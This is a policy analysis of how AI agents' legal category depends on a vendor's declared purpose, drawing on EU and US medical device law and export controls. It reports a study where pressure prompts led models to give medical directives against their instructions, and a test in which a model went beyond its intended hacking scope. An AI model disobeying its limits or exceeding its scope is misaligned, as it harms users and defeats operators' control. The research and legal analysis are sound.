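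The comparison with related products separates evasion from confusion. If customs codes were merely hard to understand, importers would put goods in a higher-taxed category about as often as in a lower-taxed one, and there would be no reason for the errors to grow with the money at stake. However, the method can't show that any particular importer lied, and it can't distinguish an importer who honestly resolves every doubt in its own favour from one who knowingly files a false declaration.

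Mengistu and Molla (2023), in *Tax evasion and missing imports*, found similar relabelling in Ethiopia, where evasion rose with the tax rate importers effectively paid but not with the official rate. If AI providers behave the same way, their classifications will depend more on what the high-risk duties cost in practice, after any simplifications and unofficial leniency, than on what the Act says.

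No comparable study exists for AI, and one would need two things that the customs researchers had. One is a separate record of the same activity from someone with no stake in its category. For an agent, independent reviewers could sort a sample of logs by task and compare them with the provider's stated purpose. The other is a difference in cost between otherwise similar firms. Once the duties apply in December 2027, the 750-employee limit could create that difference, since firms just below it can qualify for a lower maximum fine than those just above it. If the smaller firms more often excluded recruitment from their stated purpose while their agents kept doing it, confusion would be an unlikely explanation. The test would be imperfect because firms below the limit also get simpler paperwork, which lowers C and should make them more willing to comply.

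## What does medical law show about relying on a stated purpose?

The AI Act's concept of intended purpose closely resembles one that EU medical device law has used for decades. Under both, a product's legal category depends on what its maker says it is for. Courts have therefore already dealt with products that could do more than their makers admitted. EU judges have mostly accepted the maker's description, while American regulators may also consider how the maker behaves and who buys the product. Doctors often use drugs for unapproved purposes, but they are licensed and accountable for their decisions, and the user of an office agent usually isn't.

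### A brain monitor outside device law

In 2012 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the Dutch company BioSemi's ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition. According to the law firm Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), BioSemi's promotional material described it as "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease". BioSemi had therefore not given it the CE marking that medical devices need.

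A competitor, Brain Products, sold clinics a similar system that carried the marking. It argued that ActiveTwo needed the marking too, because doctors could use it for diagnosis regardless of its marketing. The Court disagreed, holding that nobody can require a product's certification as a medical device if its manufacturer does not conceive it for medical purposes. The Court noted that the law consistently referred to patients, while ActiveTwo's subjects were healthy volunteers. It also cited a recital under which general-purpose software does not become a medical device when someone uses it in a healthcare setting.

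This means that the vendor of a general-purpose agent does not become a maker of medical devices just because the agent can work out a drug dose.

The Court did not decide what happens if a manufacturer disclaims medical use but sells to hospitals anyway. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports that the Advocate General, who advised the Court in the case, had suggested that a product whose nature is solely medical should count as a device even if its maker describes it differently. That test would cover a mislabelled pacemaker but not an office agent, which has other uses.

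### Prescribing software and the drug dose

A 2017 case before the Court was much closer to the drug-dose question. France had required certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France objected that some of this software already had a CE marking as a medical device, so France could not add another procedure. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) distinguishes between functions that can look very similar to users.

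| What the software does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Checks a patient's data against the drug a doctor is considering, to detect interactions or an excessive dose | Yes |
| Stores, collects or transmits patient data | No |
| Names the generic version of a drug | No |
| Shows the contraindications from the drug maker's own instructions | No |

The software has to use data about a particular patient to produce new information for that patient's treatment, but it does not have to act on the body.

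Software with at least one medical function is a medical device "in respect of that function". If a product combines medical and other modules, only the medical ones need the CE marking, and the manufacturer has to identify the boundaries between the modules. Under the AI Act, by contrast, one listed use in an agent's intended purpose makes the whole agent high-risk. The modular approach would suit an office agent's mixed workload better, but a language model has no separate module for doses, and the same model that answers a dose question also drafts the emails. A vendor could create a boundary by sending dose questions to a separate, certified tool, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

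Even software that performs the first function in the table is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a specifically medical purpose. The Court repeated the point from Brain Products that use in a medical context is not enough. Prescribing software easily meets the purpose condition, but an assistant for contracts and calendars doesn't.

### Does the product have to work as a device?

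On 2 July 2026, the Court clarified that a medical device needs both a medical purpose stated by its manufacturer and an objective medical function, according to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026). The case concerned blank wristbands for identifying patients. A German association argued that they were medical devices because the manufacturer's advertising had cited statistics on medical errors and the "five rights" of giving medication, such as the right patient and the right dose. The wristbands met neither requirement, since the advertising described their actual use only as identification, and a name badge would have worked as well.

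Osborne Clarke adds that a manufacturer cannot take a real device outside the rules by removing medical language, which is true if its other materials still show a medical use. But if a product must meet both conditions to count as a device, one whose maker consistently describes a non-medical purpose fails the first, however well it performs a medical function. The ruling makes it harder for advertising to turn an ordinary product into a device, but it does much less about a product that works like a device and is described as an ordinary one. That second problem is the more likely one with general-purpose agents.

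Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?*, a law firm's commentary on the same case, recommends assessing AI tools feature by feature. It suggests that software that transcribes consultations may be administrative, while software that proposes doses is more likely to be a device. This is sensible advice for a hospital product with a fixed list of features, but the vendor of an office agent may never have listed dose advice as a feature.

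### How American regulators infer intent

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can look beyond the manufacturer's description of a product. The agency's medical device rule, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA explained when it revised the rule in the Federal Register (2021) that evidence of this intent can include what the firm says, how it designed the product and the circumstances of its distribution. A parallel rule covers drugs.

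Some companies wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused because firms could then avoid regulation by leaving out the claims or making false ones. It cited a case in which people sold balloons of nitrous oxide in the car park at a rock concert. The sellers didn't need a label to tell buyers what the gas was for, and the court thought the missing label might strengthen the case against them. In other cases, sellers had labelled synthetic marijuana as incense and "not for human consumption", and courts still treated the product as a drug.

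A similar rule for AI agents would let an authority examine a vendor's customers, sales training and software connections as well as its documents. Suppose a vendor forbids using its agent for recruitment in the manual, but builds a connector for applicant-tracking software and trains its sales staff to approach HR departments. Under such a rule, the authority could treat that conduct as evidence of the agent's real purpose. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, the authority would have to find the inconsistency in the vendor's own materials.

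The American approach makes a product's category harder to predict. The FDA calls the question fact-specific, and a case may turn on one piece of evidence or require several. This troubled firms enough that the revision took six years. The agency proposed it in 2015, issued a final version in 2017 that never took effect, and started again in 2020. Under EU law, a vendor can at least make a reasonable guess about its product's category by reading its own documents.

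### What does knowing about an unapproved use prove?

The old American rule gave a manufacturer's knowledge much more weight. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, a manufacturer that knew buyers would use its device for another purpose had to provide adequate labelling for that purpose. Read literally, the rule could make a company responsible for uses it had only heard about.

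The 2021 version removed this sentence. The FDA no longer treats a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that healthcare providers prescribe or use its product that way. But the agency refused to delete the word "solely", so this knowledge can still support a case alongside other evidence. The agency also says it doesn't need to prove direct promotion.

A footnote in the Federal Register restricts this protection to products that already have at least one lawful medical use, and the rule mentions only use by healthcare providers. A general-purpose agent has no authorised medical use, and an employee who asks it about a dose may not be a healthcare provider. If a vendor's logs showed a thousand dose questions a day from office workers, the vendor could not rely on the protection. The FDA could count the vendor's knowledge of those questions as evidence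 that the agent is a medical device, though that knowledge wouldn't automatically make it one. The case would be much stronger if the vendor had also used the questions to improve the agent's dosing answers.

Under paragraph 12, by contrast, a vendor's knowledge of how customers use its agent appears to be irrelevant. The American rule is a workable compromise that treats this knowledge as relevant without making the vendor responsible for every odd use it notices.

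The rule also has a rough equivalent of Article 25. A distributor that intends a product for a different use than its supplier did must provide labelling for the new use. This requirement applies to companies that pass the product on, whereas Article 25 can turn an ordinary customer into a provider.

### Doctors may depart from the label, but makers may not promote it

Off-label use means using a drug or device for a condition, patient group or dose that its approval doesn't cover. The FDA generally doesn't interfere when healthcare professionals do this for individual patients, and a statute protects their right to do so with devices. A manufacturer doesn't have to check how a doctor plans to use an approved product before supplying it. But the manufacturer may not promote the unapproved use, apart from certain kinds of scientific communication that the FDA tolerates.

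In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in the United States in 2001 was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. The figures are old and cover only doctors' offices, but they show that a drug's declared purpose can be a poor predictor of its actual use, even when every prescriber has medical training.

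Companies can face very large penalties for illegal promotion. Pfizer agreed in 2009 to pay $2.3 billion to settle American criminal and civil cases over its promotion of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion in 2012, though that also covered unreported safety data and drug pricing. Whistleblowers provided much of the evidence in the Pfizer case. Regulators that look at a company's conduct often depend on people who work there to describe it.

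American drug law therefore gives professionals leeway to depart from a drug's stated purpose but is strict with sellers that encourage it. The AI Act puts more of the burden on the user, who may take on a provider's duties under Article 25, and less on a vendor that has excluded the use.

Drug law is lenient with doctors for good reasons. A doctor examines the patient, knows the alternatives and can lose the right to practise after a serious mistake. The drug has also passed safety tests for at least one use. When an HR manager asks an agent to rank applicants, the agent may not have been tested for any high-risk use, and the manager needs no licence to act on the result. There is therefore good reason for the AI Act to be stricter with the manager than drug law is with a doctor, but less reason for it to be more lenient with the vendor than drug law is with a drug manufacturer.

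### "For research only"

Laboratories need chemicals and instruments that are not approved for treating patients, so a label such as "for research only" has a legitimate use. But it also gives sellers an easy way to avoid a regulated category. The FDA describes sellers who put the label on products containing the active ingredients of Viagra or Botox, then offered them as cheaper alternatives to the approved drugs. In one case it cites, *United States v. Livdahl*, the buyers included doctors who wanted an inexpensive substitute for Botox.

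BioSemi's disclaimer served the same legal function as those labels, but it was true, since researchers did use ActiveTwo for research. To tell the difference, an authority would have had to look beyond the wording and ask who bought the product, in what quantities, and what help the seller gave them. If BioSemi had sold mostly to neurology clinics, its disclaimer would have been as misleading as the label on the fake Botox. The Court of Justice did not resolve that situation.

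AI vendors could similarly label a recruitment feature "for evaluation only". That would be reasonable for a three-week trial on last year's applications. The label would no longer be believable if an HR department were still using the feature on current applicants two years later, with help from the vendor's support staff. An authority could learn of this continued use from invoices and support records, without judging individual tasks.

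### Models that give medical advice despite instructions

Vendors of general-purpose language models usually say their products are not for medical advice, and the FDA doesn't regulate them as medical devices. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep two such models within that limit.

The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as a decision support tool in a doctor's office. The tool had no FDA authorisation, so it could support a health professional but must not give specific directives, especially in an emergency. Each model received a question about preventive care, then an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran five medical scenarios five times each, so each figure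 below is based on 25 responses. They then repeated the tests with 48 examples from FDA guidance added to the instructions.

| Request | GPT-4 responses that resembled a device's | Llama-3 responses that resembled a device's |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, with or without examples | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, with or without examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, without examples | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with examples | 68% | 76% |

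The instructions worked for routine questions but failed in emergencies. Adding the examples didn't reliably help. After the intern's plea, Llama-3 gave device-like answers about twice as often with the examples as without them. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well follow such instructions better. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might have worked.

Following the instructions might also have been worse for the patient. In the overdose scenario, GPT-4 advised calling the emergency services and giving naloxone, which is what a bystander should do. Weissman and colleagues call all the advice clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their table, which lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. A vendor that makes its agent refuse medical tasks therefore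 has to decide what the agent should do in an emergency, and it should probably at least tell the user to call an ambulance.

The experiment is useful evidence about exclusions in general. A vendor can easily write "do not rank job applicants" into its agent's instructions, just as the researchers wrote their rules. The agent may obey when the request is plain and routine but not when a user is under pressure and the forbidden answer is the most helpful one.

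Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to one medical use. They admit that nobody knows how best to test such a broad product for safety.

### Disclaimers and the FDA's 2026 guidance

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four criteria:

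1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

Software for patients and carers cannot meet the third criterion. If it meets the definition of a device, the FDA's ordinary device policies still apply, although the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of this software.

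The revision loosened the rules somewhat. The FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A companion document on low-risk wellness products also relaxed the FDA's approach to some products that measure things like blood glucose. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the decision support guidance is not a fundamental shift. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that neither FDA document specifically mentions AI, even though the FDA's commissioner presented both as promoting AI innovation. Readers therefore largely have to infer how the FDA would treat general-purpose chatbots.

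In a 2023 blog post, the UK's regulator, the MHRA, said that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developer built or adapted it for a medical purpose, or claimed that people could use it for one. This is close to the EU approach, since classification depends on the developer's choices and claims.

Meanwhile, warnings have become rarer in the models' own answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often answers about medical images and clinical questions included a medical disclaimer. The share fell from 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025, according to a summary by eMarketer. Telling users to see a doctor didn't count as a disclaimer, so the models may still have been giving that advice, as those in *Curbside Chatbots* usually did.

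A disclaimer in the terms of service is weaker evidence of a product's purpose if it never appears in the product's answers. Martin and Peile (2026), writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argue that the FDA should regulate ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health assistant, as a device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that regulation should cover chatbots that act like therapists.

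The argument about ChatGPT Health is stronger in the United States, where a company's decision to build a dedicated health product can itself be evidence of intent. In the EU, an argument based only on what a chatbot does would conflict with Brain Products. But the maker of a health assistant has said much more about medicine than the vendor of an office agent, and its advertising could well establish the medical purpose that EU law requires.

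### Is the office agent a medical device?

Suppose an employee of the 400-person company asks the agent how much of a painkiller to take. Under EU device law, whether the agent counts as a medical device depends on what it does and how its vendor presents it.

| What the agent does | Vendor offers a general office tool | Vendor advertises help with doses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the drug maker's leaflet | Not a device | Probably not a device |
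| Adjusts the dose for the employee's weight, illnesses and other drugs | Probably not a device | Probably a device, for that function |

Only one of the four combinations is likely to bring the agent under device law. The AI Act wouldn't change that, because it does not extend product law to new products, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines.

If a vendor promises help with any task, paragraph 12 brings CV sorting under the high-risk rules. Oddly, the same promise helps keep the dose advice unregulated under device law, because it makes the software look general-purpose, even though a wrong dose could injure someone the same day.

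In the United States, the intended user also matters. If the vendor offered the agent to nurses and the agent explained its reasoning, it might meet the FDA's four criteria and fall outside the definition of a device, but it could not if the vendor offered the same function to employees. The vendor of a general office agent has probably specified neither group, so the FDA would have to infer the intended use from the vendor's conduct. A few questions about doses among thousands of office tasks would be weak evidence.

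### What doesn't carry over to agents

Medical law can allow considerable departures from the stated purpose because a qualified person usually makes the decision. A company could do something similar for the dose question by having its agent refer such questions to an occupational nurse. This would be harder for recruitment, because recruiters have no equivalent licence that could be taken away.

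A drug stays the same when a doctor prescribes it off-label, so years of evidence about its side effects remain useful. But an agent's behaviour can change with a model update or a new tool, and its record with invoices is weak evidence of how fairly it ranks people.

EU law does classify some AI by what happens when it fails. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if a malfunction could cause carbon monoxide to form. The provider has less control over the result of this test because it depends on the danger a malfunction would create. However, the test applies only to components of regulated products. Extending it to office agents would require new legislation, and lawmakers would have to define failure for tasks such as ranking applicants, where the harm is unfairness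 that may go unnoticed.

Looking at a vendor's conduct would be easier to adopt and would deal with false labels, but it depends on patterns that take months to build up. When a manager asks the agent to clear a mailbox, the agent could not use the FDA's rule or the Court of Justice's judgments to determine whether its next step counts as recruitment.

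## What do dual-use controls show about relying on a declared end use?

Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. A fast computer can forecast the weather or simulate a missile, and the seller often can't tell which the buyer has in mind. Export controls therefore depend on what the item is as well as what the buyer says it is for. The buyer's statement helps when the buyer is honest, but in recent cases over AI chips, prosecutors have described buyers with convincing papers and, in one case, thousands of fake servers to show inspectors.

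### What the item is and what it is for

The EU decides which exports to control mainly by their technical features. Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) lists items by features such as speed, precision or chemical composition. An exporter needs authorisation to send a listed item outside the EU, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. The Commission updates the list every year, according to Austria's economy ministry, and a shorter list of very sensitive items also applies to transfers between member states.

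No list can include everything that would help a weapons programme, so Article 4 adds a catch-all rule based on use. It covers unlisted items that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. For example, an ordinary pump can need a licence if it is going to a nerve agent plant.

An exporter's obligations depend largely on what it knows. It needs a licence if the authority has informed it of such a use. If it already knows of the use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states can also require a licence on suspicion. Flanders and Wallonia do so where an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" one of these uses, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

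American law combines the two tests in much the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains a list of controlled items, and separate end-use rules can restrict unlisted ones. "Knowledge" under these rules includes awareness that a restricted end use is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts.

Annex III of the AI Act has only the use-based half of this system. A list of technical features would be harder to evade with careful wording, but it would work poorly for office agents. Missile parts need unusual precision, so a precision threshold exempts most ordinary machines. But any office agent can do the reading, comparing and writing needed to sort job applications, so a capability test for recruitment would cover all of them. A technical test is more promising for hacking and biology, where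 stronger models help much more than weaker ones and developers can measure the difference.

### Who decides at each step

| Step | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the item | Exporter, or the agency if the exporter asks | Technical specifications |
| Stating the end use | Buyer, in a signed statement | The buyer's own plans |
| Looking for warning signs | Exporter | The order, the customer and the delivery route |
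| Granting or refusing a licence | Agency | The application, intelligence, occasionally a visit |
| Requiring a licence by notice | Agency | Information the exporter may not have |
| Checking after delivery | Agency | An inspection at the buyer's premises |

An end-use statement names the end user and the purpose of the goods, and often includes a promise not to pass them on. It resembles a deployer declaration, but it usually covers a particular order, and lying in the statement can be a crime.

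Even if it has the statement, an exporter that notices a warning sign must ask about it and get a satisfactory answer before shipping. BIS publishes a list of these "red flags", such as a buyer that declines routine installation, a delivery address that belongs to a freight forwarder, or a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers.

A similar duty would suit the vendor of an office agent. If a customer connected software that didn't fit the use it had declared, the vendor would have to ask why and block the connection if it got no good answer. The vendor could do this without reading every request. The AI Act doesn't clearly impose such a duty on a vendor whose agent is outside the high-risk category.

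An exporter in doubt can ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify an item or advise on a planned transaction. The rules give BIS 14 days for a classification and 30 for advice. The wait is worthwhile because one answer covers every identical machine the exporter sells.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports about 30,500 licence applications in the calendar year, with an average processing time of 62 days. Licensing is therefore too slow to be a model for approving an agent's individual tasks.

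The notice procedure is easier to copy. An agency that has intelligence about a buyer can tell one exporter that sales to that buyer need a licence, without changing the list for everyone else. A market surveillance authority with a similar power could tell a vendor that a particular recruitment firm was using its agent to select candidates, and that the vendor could no longer treat this as an excluded use. The authority would first have to learn about the firm's use of the agent, probably from a complaint.

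### How often do inspections confirm the declared use?

Governments sometimes visit the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS rates such a check as favourable if the buyer is complying, unfavourable if there are signs of a breach, and unverified if the officer couldn't complete it. The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for arms exports.

| Checks | Number | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified |
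|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, mainly related to Russia or Belarus, fiscal years 2022 and 2023 | 676 | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) |
| Blue Lantern, cases closed in fiscal year 2025 | More than 350 | About 73% | 27% | Not a separate group |

The BIS figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), and the Blue Lantern figures come from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The two programmes differ less than the table implies, because Blue Lantern rates a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, while BIS would rate it as unverified. BIS's unverified and unfavourable checks together total 20%.

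Most of these failures don't prove that a buyer lied. The most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern result was refusal to cooperate (55 cases). Another 29 cases involved damaging information about the foreign party or doubts about its reliability. In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm the order or the delivery, and in nine they couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed. The unfavourable share also varies a lot from year to year, and was more than one-third in fiscal year 2024.

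The results also don't measure the overall share of false declarations, because officials choose suspicious cases to check. BIS specialists look for high-risk shipments, and the State Department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names. The failure rates of 20% and 27% among these cases are probably higher than the rate among ordinary buyers.

It would be possible to correct for this if the agency chose its cases consistently, but the Inspector General's audit found that it did not. Most of the specialists interviewed didn't know about or use the main targeting guidelines. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None had carried out a risk assessment or kept records of why they picked particular shipments.

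Some favourable ratings may also be wrong, because BIS normally tells the foreign government or the company that a check is coming, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

A random sample would give a better estimate. If BIS checked 200 randomly chosen controlled shipments and found problems with ten, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 9%. This would be expensive for BIS, which has to send an officer to each warehouse, but a reviewer at a vendor that hosts its agent could read 200 randomly chosen task logs in a few days.

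### Few checks, and most of them late

Inspections are also rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 642 checks after delivery in China and Hong Kong over five years, against 9.35 million exports, or about one check per 14,600 exports. Many of those exports need no licence, so coverage of sensitive items must be higher, but the audit doesn't give a separate figure.

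Nobody had carried out 23 of the 642 checks, and managers learned this only from the auditors. In another 13 cases, the result was unsatisfactory but specialists had not put the buyer on the internal watch list, so the buyer's next order might have attracted no extra attention.

BIS completed 1,840 checks worldwide in fiscal year 2025, but only 54 took place before the goods left, or roughly one for every 565 licence applications. For nearly all exports, then, the agency bases its decision on documents and checks the goods later, if at all.

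### Dummy servers for the inspectors

The largest recent case involves servers that the American company Super Micro Computer made with advanced Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged one of the company's co-founders, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be the end user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went on to China in unmarked boxes within a few weeks in spring 2025.

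Super Micro's compliance team checked the buyer's storage site in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them. Sun then answered the officials' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

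AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager is still at large. The company is not a defendant.

If the allegations are true, senior people at the manufacturer, who stood to gain from the sales, made some of the false statements, and the company's own compliance team was among those they tried to deceive. An AI vendor that leaves its sales staff to collect customers' declarations creates a smaller version of the same problem, because a salesperson close to a quarterly target has little reason to ask whether a customer will use the agent for recruitment.

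Four other cases in the EconoTimes round-up involve cruder methods. In Tampa, a property company that had never completed a deal allegedly acted as the buyer of AI chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names the four people charged in Florida. In Los Angeles, the shipping papers listed the destination as Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to neither country required a licence at the time. Prosecutors in Houston allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that doesn't exist. The five cases have 14 defendants in all.

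The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* also describes an alleged attempt to send chips through Thailand, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a company owner. These cases are good evidence that false end-use statements can support very large sales, but we can't tell from them how common such statements are, because we see only the schemes investigators found.

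### When the use changes after the sale

In November 2026 BIS reduced its reliance on what buyers declare. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. BIS chose those countries because it sees a higher risk there that someone will send the chips on. Honest buyers covered by the rule must also wait for a licence because of what others did.

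The same rule covers uses that may begin long after delivery. A company in China can rent time on a chip in a data centre elsewhere instead of owning one. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. If the data centre starts doing this later, its owner or operator may need a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

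This is close to Article 25 of the AI Act, which makes a customer responsible when it changes a system's purpose. The American rule is easier to apply because it sets a numerical limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. BIS adds up the power of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several buildings. The operator can calculate when it will cross the limit, but an HR department has no such way to tell when summarising CVs has become selecting candidates.

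The rule still depends partly on purpose, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. The same chips can train a recommender system or a language model, so the operator has to find out what its customer is doing or take the customer's word for it.

BIS had already passed some of this work to the buyers of chips. Licence conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 for certain sales to China require the buyer to screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. The buyer then has to judge its customers' declarations, though it earns money from the customers it lets in.

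### Scientists who review their own experiments

The same problem arises in biology, where an experiment that explains how a virus spreads could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Under the 2014 American policy for institutions, the scientist in charge first assessed whether the project used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and whether it could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making a disease more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. A committee at the institution then reviewed the assessment and decided whether the work was "of concern". If it was, the institution and the funding agency agreed on a plan to reduce the risk.

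The pathogen list limits what a scientist can get wrong. A funder can see from a grant application that a laboratory works with anthrax, so it would notice if the scientist never sent the project for review. Predicting an experiment's effects takes much more judgement, and the scientist who wants to do the experiment also knows most about it. An agent that labels its own task is in a similar position, although a scientist has months to think and colleagues who can object.

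US agencies don't routinely publish how often scientists flag their own work or how often a committee disagrees with them. Under a separate 2017 framework, proposals to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens went to the health department for review, but only a handful had reached it by early 2023. Such experiments may be rare, or scientists and funders may have read the framework's definition narrowly.

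A broader US policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the president signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and, in the meantime, to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. The office missed the deadline. Self-review is especially likely to fail while policy is changing, because scientists need to know which definition to apply.

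### Verified access to AI models

AI companies face the dual-use problem in conversations, because a program's owner and a thief could use the same words to ask for its flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic block some of these requests by default, then allow part of the blocked work for users who prove certain facts about themselves.

| Programme, as launched | What the user has to show | What it unlocks | What stays forbidden |
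|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, February 2026 | Identity, or for a company an application for its whole team | Defensive security work with fewer interruptions | Malware, data theft, testing without permission |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity, April 2026 | Legitimate professional work, such as penetration testing | Security work that Claude's safeguards might otherwise block | Uses that Anthropic's policy prohibits |
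| OpenAI, life sciences, August 2025 | A legitimate use, and suitable safety and security controls at the institution | Detailed answers to dual-use biology questions | Help with making weapons |

Anthropic has also made vetted scientific users eligible for exemptions from its biology safeguards. OpenAI kept automated monitoring for suspicious activity in its cybersecurity programme, so verified users still faced something like a post-shipment check, much more often than BIS can carry one out.

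These programmes verify the user much better than the task. An identity check can establish that someone works for a hospital's security team, but not which system they will test or whether a colleague has borrowed the account. The same limit applied to the Southeast Asian server buyer, which was a real company with a real address.

### The server check

In the 400-person company, an employee asked the office agent to check a server for a known vulnerability. Export law probably doesn't apply to this, because the company is checking its own machine and no goods or technology leave the EU. That could change if the agent wrote a tool for breaking into the server and sent it to a contractor outside the EU, perhaps just to get a second opinion. The EU's control list includes some items related to intrusion software.

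The AI provider needs to know whether the company is allowed to test that server. Verified access would help a little, because the provider would know that the request came from an identifiable business with an IT department and could hold someone responsible afterwards. The company may not need special access for a simple check against a published list of flaws. It would be more likely to need it if the agent had to break in to prove that a flaw was exploitable.

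Permission depends on the target, though. If the employee mistypes one digit of the server's address, a verified company ends up probing a stranger's machine. A better control would restrict the agent's network access to addresses that the company has shown it owns. The vendor could check ownership once, much as an exporter classifies a machine once, and software could enforce the restriction for every later task.

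In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope in some runs, even though the institute was about as trustworthy as a user can be. Verifying the user didn't prevent this, because the user didn't choose the targets.

### China's draft controls

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not foreign customers' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

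A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to install a restricted model on a bank's servers in Frankfurt, while the bank could send the same questions to the model in Shanghai without one. This makes more sense as a way to keep control of the technology than as a way to regulate what the bank does with the answers, because a model that stays in Shanghai remains under its owner's control. Licensing installations is also practical because each happens once and an official can examine it, whereas a popular model may answer millions of questions a day.

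The American rule of November 2026 covers remote use only of chips, and only above a high threshold. Neither government has tried to license individual requests.

### From shipments to tasks

A server stays in the same technical category unless someone changes its parts, and an officer can still look for it a year after delivery. The agent may finish ranking 120 applicants in four minutes, after which only the log is left to inspect.

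Logs can be easier to inspect than a warehouse, because a vendor that hosts its agent can search all of them without announcing a visit. But a customer that runs the agent on its own servers also controls the logs, just as the buyer in the Super Micro case controlled the storage site. An authority should give more weight to logs that the customer could not have edited. Even a complete, accurate log of what the agent did only sometimes shows the employee's purpose.

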